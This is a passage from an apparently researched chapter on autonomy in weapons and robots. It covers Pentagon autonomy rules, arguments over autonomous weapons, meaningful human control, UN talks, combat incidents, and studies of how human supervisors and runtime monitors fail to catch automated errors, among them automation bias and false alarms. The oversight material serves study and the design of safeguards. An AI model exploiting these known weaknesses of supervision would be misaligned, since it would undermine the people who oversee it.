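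The maker also needs a way to loosen limits that have proved too tight. It can record how often the robot stopped, how often someone was actually in its path and how close it came to each person, then relax one condition and test again. The delivery robot might add daytime trips on one floor before it goes near the emergency department. Each extension needs its own evidence because the new trips differ from the earlier ones.

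Agility plans to widen its market in this way. It started in factories and warehouses, and hopes to move into restricted areas of hospitals and shops, then places open to the public, and eventually homes, with stronger evidence at each stage. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of work in customers' facilities. Those hours are useful evidence about whether Digit can lift boxes and keep its balance, but much weaker evidence about whether it will crouch in time when a worker walks around a corner, because the earlier Digits worked behind barriers.

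## Autonomy in weapons: the arguments, the rules and the record

A warehouse robot is safe if it hurts nobody, so its maker can prevent much of the danger by keeping it a minimum distance from people. A weapon is meant to do harm, so its limits must allow only the harm that its user intends and the law permits. Armed forces nevertheless describe those limits in terms familiar to buyers of delivery robots: where the machine may act, for how long, against what, and what it must do when it can't comply.

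### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Selection is the important part, so a missile that steers itself for 50 kilometres isn't autonomous in this sense if a person chose its target.

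A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding and tracking candidates, timing the shot and homing in. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving into a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could pursue a chosen target after losing contact with the operator, but a person still flew them until the final dive.

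An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets while a person watches and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. This arrangement is called "human on the loop". The Phalanx gun on many warships can work this way. Its radar searches for incoming missiles, and the gun tracks and fires at them unless a sailor intervenes. The directive classes supervised weapons as autonomous, although people often treat them as a milder category.

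A simple rule is enough to make a weapon autonomous if the rule picks the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives into whatever is emitting them. It needs no supervisor after launch. Just Security considers it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, although it predates the learned policies that now worry people.

The boundary between the classes is least clear for groups of targets. Under the directive, an operator can select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but a whole model of tank is too general. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to ten kilometres away, which leaves an area of more than 300 square kilometres to search. If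 the drones search that area and attack the tanks they find, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected the targets.

A weapon can also change class without any visible change to its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack, so Just Security classes them as potentially autonomous weapons that their users operate as semi-autonomous ones. If a limit exists only in a unit's procedures, an order can remove it quickly, and an inspector who took the drone apart might find no evidence that the limit had ever applied.

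### The case for letting weapons choose

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army funded, made the best-known humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He cited an army survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten reported mistreating non-combatants and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He argued that a robot doesn't panic or want to avenge its comrades. Because it has no life to protect, it can also hold its fire until it is sure, in situations where a frightened soldier at a checkpoint would shoot.

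Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a runtime monitor that would sit between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The monitor's limits would come from the laws of war and the rules of the mission. Arkin claimed that such a machine could eventually behave better than people do, though not that it would behave perfectly. He later supported a moratorium until someone had shown that it would behave better than people.

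The argument is strongest for crimes that soldiers commit out of rage or fear, and weaker for mistakes caused by bad information. During the war in Iran in 2026, the United States hit a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An ethical governor using the same records would have allowed the attack.

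Arkin's comparison is also less favourable to autonomy if the alternative is a remote pilot. Someone who steers a drone from a bunker doesn't have to fire in self-defence either, so remote control already provides much of the calm that Arkin wanted from autonomy. A soldier's emotions also sometimes save lives, as when pity makes him refuse an order that a robot would carry out.

The American government made a similar case to other states in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. It argued that automated target recognition could make attacks more accurate, and that using machines that can be put at risk reduces the need to fire immediately in self-defence. These arguments support developing particular functions, most of which would also improve a weapon that waits for a person's approval.

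Speed is a better reason to remove that approval. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of five metres. The earth's curvature hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in just over 90 seconds, which might be long enough for a crew to identify it and approve a shot. At 1,000 metres a second it arrives in 28 seconds. Suppose also that the ship's last gun has a range of one and a half kilometres. Even the slower missile crosses that distance in five seconds, and several may arrive together. A person can decide beforehand that the gun should fire at anything approaching that way, but can't usefully approve each target.

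The Pentagon expects such pressure to spread beyond defence. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas". Branwen's argument that human approval becomes the slowest step is stronger here than in a laundry, because the side that waits may lose the ship. But if both sides automate for that reason, neither will have much time to correct a mistake before the other's machines respond.

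Radio jamming is another reason to give drones some autonomy. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, and near the ground it may lose its signal behind a hill or a building even without jamming. If it can fly those 18 seconds alone, the enemy has to break the link earlier or shoot the drone down. This is a persuasive argument for self-guidance, but it supports less autonomy than people sometimes infer, since the operator can choose the target before the signal fails. A drone needs to choose its own target only if it will lose contact before anyone has seen the target.

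### The case against

A weapon can work as intended without its user knowing exactly what it will do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians. To judge whether destroying a radar is worth the risk to the people beside it, a commander needs some idea of which radar the weapon will find and who will be there at the time.

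The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, bases much of its opposition on this unpredictability. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), it contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable once it has been fired. The contrast isn't absolute. An artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't know exactly whom it will hit either, but it knows where the shells will land and roughly when, and it can find out who is in the wood.

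Weapons that target people pose an additional problem, because it is unlawful to attack a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, provided he doesn't keep fighting or try to escape. Software might learn to recognise raised hands, but it would have more trouble with a man lying still beside his rifle, who might be unconscious or might be a sniper. The difference depends on his condition and intentions, and the camera shows only his posture. People also get this wrong, particularly when watching through a drone's camera, but they can wait, look for blood, or consider what the man was doing a minute ago. Fewer of these questions arise when the target is a tank, which is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict most others.

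Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects to machines killing people even if they become good at it. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he compares the decision to kill with a court's decision. He argues that the laws of war, like other laws, need interpretation, and that someone who may be killed has a right to have somebody capable of judgment consider whether the killing is justified. A machine that applies a rule hasn't considered anything, so a killing it decides on is arbitrary even if a good judge would have made the same decision. Asaro's objection is therefore separate from Robert Sparrow's better-known worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible afterwards.

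A supporter of Arkin would object that if a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in the same battles, banning it to protect the dignity of those killed would lead to more deaths. Artillery presents another difficulty for Asaro's principle, because gunners rarely consider the people under their shells one by one. Requiring individual consideration would therefore rule out much of conventional warfare. The principle could instead require only that somebody consider the attack as a whole, but then it may permit an autonomous weapon whose user has carefully judged where, when and against what it will act.

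Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, combines the practical and moral objections. According to Anews, it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Guns that shoot down missiles at sea are therefore not its main concern. The ICRC has a similar position. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that ICRC legal director Cordula Droege accepts that some autonomous weapons are permissible but regards machines' targeting of human beings as a moral boundary.

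### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The phrase means that people should understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to direct its effects and answer for them. Diplomats liked it partly because it left open how much was enough. The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more exact. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the United States had kept the standard flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

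In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what such control requires. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person can accept as their own. They set two conditions for meaningful human control.

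The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a commander may want to destroy a missile launcher but would call off the attack if a school bus pulled up beside it. The weapon then has to behave differently when the bus arrives, though it doesn't have to understand why.

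The other condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This condition is not met if the engineer knows the software but will never hear of the village, and the commander knows the village but wrongly thinks the software can recognise a school bus.

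On this account, an approval button doesn't guarantee control. Someone who presses it every time a light comes on, without knowing what the light means, is in the loop but not exercising meaningful control. Conversely, a weapon that acts alone might be under control if its behaviour reliably matches what its users would want. This resembles Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can go together. Such control is just as hard to measure, because a test on a range would show only how the weapon behaved in situations the testers thought of.

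### Applying the limits to a loitering munition

Restrictions on area, duration and type of target make the conditions easier to meet, because they reduce the number of situations in which the weapon's action would differ from its commander's decision. The ICRC has recommended such restrictions since 2021, along with limits on the situations in which armies use these weapons.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a loitering munition uses a camera to look for mobile missile launchers. It flies at 100 kilometres an hour and inspects a strip of ground 500 metres wide, so it searches 50 square kilometres an hour. In the example, there is one civilian lorry for every five square kilometres, the software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, and the munition doesn't find a real launcher first.

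| Limits | Area searched | Lorries inspected | Chance of attacking a lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel only (two hours) | 100 km² | 20 | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 25 km² | 5 | 5% |
| 30 minutes, where there is a tenth of the traffic | 25 km² | 0.5 on average | 0.5% |

Shortening the flight also reduces the chance of finding a real launcher, by roughly the same proportion. Restricting the munition to a quiet area works better if the launchers are there, since it removes lorries from the search without removing targets. A short flight has another advantage, not shown in the table, in that the commander's knowledge of the area has less time to become outdated. A road that was empty when the munition took off may be full of refugees two hours later.

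A limit on target type could do more than either. If the munition attacked only sources of military radar signals, as the Harpy is designed to do, it would ignore the lorries. But if the enemy parked the radar next to a clinic, the munition would have no way to detect the clinic, even though its presence would give the commander a strong reason to stop. The area limit therefore has to exclude places with clinics. The commander also has to know that the seeker can't detect buildings, because otherwise she won't draw the boundary in the right place.

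Limits of this kind reduce a munition's military value, since an enemy who learns of them will adapt. A radar crew that knows each munition stops searching after 30 minutes can switch its radar off for 31. A long flight is useful partly because it deters the crew from switching the radar on, even if the munition never hits anything. An enemy can also move launchers into villages that the munition must avoid. Armies will therefore want to keep their limits secret, which makes it harder for anyone else to check that they have set them.

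The munition also needs a fallback. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended must end the attack or get more input from an operator. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the munition can only end the attack. It might dive into an empty field chosen before launch, or disarm itself, though a faulty disarming mechanism could endanger people living nearby.

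### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons without requiring a human in the loop. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and controls that a trained operator can understand. Most autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The department's under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the official in charge of research for the first and the official in charge of acquisition for the second.

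The directive exempts supervised weapons from this review if they target only equipment, not people, and defend a base, a crewed ship or an uncrewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. These are much the same weapons that concern the ICRC least. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need, when commanders are most likely to want an untested weapon.

Officials have described these rules as stricter than they are. One told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further input from an operator. The official may have been describing current practice, which could well be stricter. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has fielded such an offensive weapon. But a practice is easier to change than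 a rule, and the revised targeting doctrine describes a future move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS reported a deadline of early September, so a new edition may already have replaced the 2023 text. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revision, because the military wants weapons that work reliably. He would rather see Congress write the human role into law.

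*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms, records of how they selected their targets, and a way for an operator to supervise them and intervene. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon.

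NOTUS points out that the Senate text doesn't explain what appropriate human judgment would look like. The required features don't make up for this, because a weapon could have a stop button, a monitor and a perfect log while its operator has four seconds to decide and no idea what the software is detecting. The log may still be the most useful requirement, since without one investigators can't tell after an attack whether a person or a machine chose the target. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but in the same year the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

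Compliance with existing guidance is patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects aren't weapons, and some were at an early stage. Still, it matters that the office teaching these principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

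On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes his view that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command.

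The command doesn't exist yet. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin work, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this type. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though he may need legislation for the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. Support for the command in the defence bill looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

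"Autonomous" in the command's name covers unmanned systems in general, including many that a person steers, so creating the command wouldn't by itself authorise any weapon to choose targets. It is likely to conflict with the directive over updates, because software has to change every few weeks to keep up with the enemy's tactics. Under the 2023 rules, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or environment change substantially. If officials interpret "substantially" strictly, the weapons will fall behind, but if they interpret it loosely, a series of small, unreviewed changes could make a weapon very different from the one they approved.

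### Two more years in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few states can block any proposal.

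The convention's seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, so a binding protocol remains possible.

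According to Világgazdaság's *Megállapodtak a „gyilkos robotokról" szóló ENSZ-tárgyalások folytatásáról* (2026), citing Reuters, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while about a hundred countries supported them. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It had pointed to a resolution that 163 states supported in a General Assembly committee in October. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

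In September the experts reached consensus on possible elements of an instrument, including that people remain responsible for the use of force and that weapons comply with international law. States that oppose a treaty can accept these elements easily because they mostly restate existing obligations. A ban on targeting people and enforceable limits on area and time would be harder to agree on, because they would constrain the states developing the weapons.

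Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, without the opponents, as states did with landmines in the 1990s. They would probably get stronger rules sooner, but without the signatures of the militaries that matter most. Verification would be difficult in either forum, because the difference between a semi-autonomous drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting, which is harder to check than the number of missiles a country has.

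### What has happened in combat

Ship defences have the longest record. The US Navy has used Phalanx since 1980, and in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile. But during an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The crew ejected safely, and investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early. On land, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

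The record supports autonomy in the conditions that ship defences were built for. An object that skims the sea towards a warship at 300 metres a second is rarely civilian, and the gun fires only at short range for a few seconds at a time. The record provides little evidence about a weapon that spends an hour over a town searching for lorries, because most of what it detects there will be civilian.

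The most cited case of an autonomous attack on people comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down the troops and their convoys. It said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

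The report doesn't establish that a robot killed someone on its own initiative, though news outlets soon ran headlines claiming that one had. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do, which isn't evidence of the mode in which anyone used it, and the passage groups it with other weapons, so a reader can't tell which of them carried out a given attack. The panel also doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that was choosing its own targets. Even if a drone had no data link when it attacked, an operator could have selected the target before the link ended. According to Just Security, the manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes, and it disputes the claim that the drone was fully autonomous. The episode shows that an autonomous attack may have been technically possible in 2020, and that outsiders had no good way to find out whether one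 happened.

Drones in Ukraine provide much better evidence of a narrower kind of autonomy. Qubit reports that the war has produced "last-mile" drones, in which AI takes over on the final approach. If the operator has already chosen the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on air bases deep inside Russia in June 2025, worked in a similar way. Just Security writes that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust course after losing the signal, pick out targets within the group and detonate on impact.

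An operator still has less control over such a drone than over one with a working radio link. If a civilian steps out of a house during the last 18 seconds of its approach, or a vehicle's crew climbs out with their hands up, the operator can no longer call the drone off, just as no one can call off a shell in flight. The greater danger is that the software loses the chosen vehicle behind a tree and locks on to a similar one, in effect selecting a new target. A conservative design would make the drone abort when it loses sight of the original, though a unit short of drones might prefer to let it try again.

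Russia may have gone further with its V2U loitering munition, which appeared in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous weapon that can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine can examine wreckage, so its account deserves weight, but Ukraine is describing an enemy's weapon. The account also covers only what the V2U can do, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. None of these cases therefore tests Arkin's central claim. Testing it would require comparing civilian deaths from autonomous weapons with those from human-controlled ones in similar fighting, and no army has published such a comparison.

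### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards in its contract against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang writes that the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures never before used against a prominent American technology company. An appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

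Anthropic was willing to do some military work despite the dispute. NOTUS reports that its model, Claude, helped troops identify likely targets in Iran and reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several teams could have worked at once and planned many of the attacks beforehand, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But this use of Claude exposes a gap in the directive. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what happens after somebody activates it, so a model that compiles a list of targets for people to approve doesn't count, however quickly they approve them.

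The Pentagon's policy rests on the reasonable principle that elected governments and the law, rather than a software company, should decide how an army fights. But there is little law on autonomous weapons and the directive is under revision, so "any lawful use" leaves a great deal to the department's discretion. A supplier also knows things about its model's failures that the buyer may not, and it has good reason to refuse a use for which it thinks the model is too unreliable. A court can uphold the government's exclusion of a supplier without deciding whether a language model should choose whom to kill. A victory for Anthropic would not have settled that question either, because the Pentagon could have bought a model from a company that accepted its terms.

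## Whether a human supervisor can catch a robot's mistakes

An army that uses a model to compile targets and a hospital that uses a robot to deliver drugs can both have a person approve each proposal, or watch the machine and stop it if necessary. This safeguard works only if the person can recognise a mistake in time to prevent harm, and is still paying attention after weeks without seeing a mistake.

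### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on a human supervisor comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. The operators of an automated plant have to watch the machinery and take over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

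Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a novice again. They will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they will need more skill than usual.

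The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before they took control, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm gets no such preparation.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even operators who stay attentive face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions.

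She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that suggestion is "laughable", practise on a simulator. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

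Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, and it applies best to processes that nobody can safely pause, such as flying an aircraft. If a delivery robot can pull into an alcove and wait, its supervisor doesn't have to take over suddenly, but monitoring it is still boring.

### When the automation breaks down

A 2014 meta-analysis tested part of this argument by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most of the participants were students working on simulated tasks, such as finding faults in a system. In nine experiments, the automation failed after working reliably for a time, and people had to do its job by hand. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched their ranking by people's performance. A score of +1 means performance always rose with automation,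 and −1 means it always fell.

More automation usually meant better performance while the automation worked (an average score of +0.51), but people who had relied on more of it tended to cope worse after a breakdown (−0.34). They also tended to be less aware of what the system was doing (−0.29). The trade-off was steepest when experimenters went from automation that analyses information to automation that also chooses the action. Across the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown.

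The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. The scores also come from rankings, so they show how consistently performance fell but not by how much. Still, the pattern supports Bainbridge and gives designers a reason to let a robot gather and analyse information while a person still helps decide what to do.

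One of the 18 experiments involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm with different kinds of automation, in routine conditions and when something went wrong. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but this experiment also had the strongest link between automation and loss of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the criteria for choosing studies in the meta-analysis were reasonable, but doubt that such results can predict performance in a complex workplace. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the danger exists than of its size in a particular warehouse.

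### Bad advice and good advice

Even an alert supervisor can miss a machine's mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people act on advice in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

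People who knew the least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge helps them understand its limits. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and these figures mainly measure how much people relied on the algorithm.

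A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, the survey respondents switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rates at 18.2% and 8.3%.

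This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took part three years after the public and knew more about AI. They had also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, although the model adjusts for this.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that distrust of good advice is much more common than acceptance of bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the percentages seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer. They cover 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, close to the total number of easy rounds with algorithmic advice expected from the design (about 1,560 and 520). If agreement rounds are included, people who answered correctly and kept their answer when the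 algorithm agreed would be counted as rejecting good advice.

Real supervisors may do worse than either group. About half the recommendations in these experiments were wrong, whereas a robot fit for sale will be right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who has approved 5,000 good deliveries can reasonably expect the next one to be good too.

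### One minute in Kuwait

The Patriot accidents of 2003 show how little a person's approval may add. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators saw a symbol on their screen for an object descending straight towards them. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

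Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Operators usually left the system on its automatic settings, which made the accidents more likely. Almost everything the people who fired on the Tornado knew about it came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. A careful person with one minute to decide and no other source of information might well have fired too.

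Distrusting machines more would not be a general solution. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An instruction to be more sceptical would not have given the Patriot operators the reason they needed to doubt their system, or the Vincennes crew the reason they needed to believe theirs.

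### Five seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over from the automated driving system. The crash happened at 9.58 pm on a dry road with street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents.

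The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never correctly classified her or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the last moments. The distances below assume a constant 40 miles an hour, roughly the car's speed just before the crash.

| Time before impact | Distance | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
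| 5.6 seconds | 100 m | Detected the pedestrian |
| 1.5 seconds | 27 m | Planned to steer around her as a stationary object |
| 1.2 seconds | 21 m | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 m | Alerted the operator that it was slowing down |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her movement, so it didn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had disabled its system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off while Uber's system drove. Uber was relying on the operator to deal with emergencies.

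A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour, so the operator could have stopped in time if she had noticed the danger about three seconds before the impact. But she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The alert came when the car was about four metres from the pedestrian, too late for anyone to respond.

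The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She had been driving for only about 19 minutes, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't explain her inattention. Uber had made such a failure more dangerous. Fortune reports that the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

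Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, better software would have protected her without requiring anyone to stay alert.

One distracted employee doesn't prove that nobody can supervise a car. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation. Some found that it left drivers with an unsuitable amount of mental work, while others found that their workload was about the same as in manual driving. Designers still can't assume that the people supervising their cars will be among the more attentive drivers.

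### Why most alarms are false

If people can't watch a robot continuously, a runtime monitor could check its actions and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Suppose the robot performs 10,000 actions and makes ten errors, and the monitor flags 90% of the errors but also wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions. It will catch nine errors, miss one, and raise about 100 false alarms. The supervisor will therefore receive about 109 alarms, of which only about one in 12 will be real.

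The proportion depends heavily on how often the robot makes mistakes.

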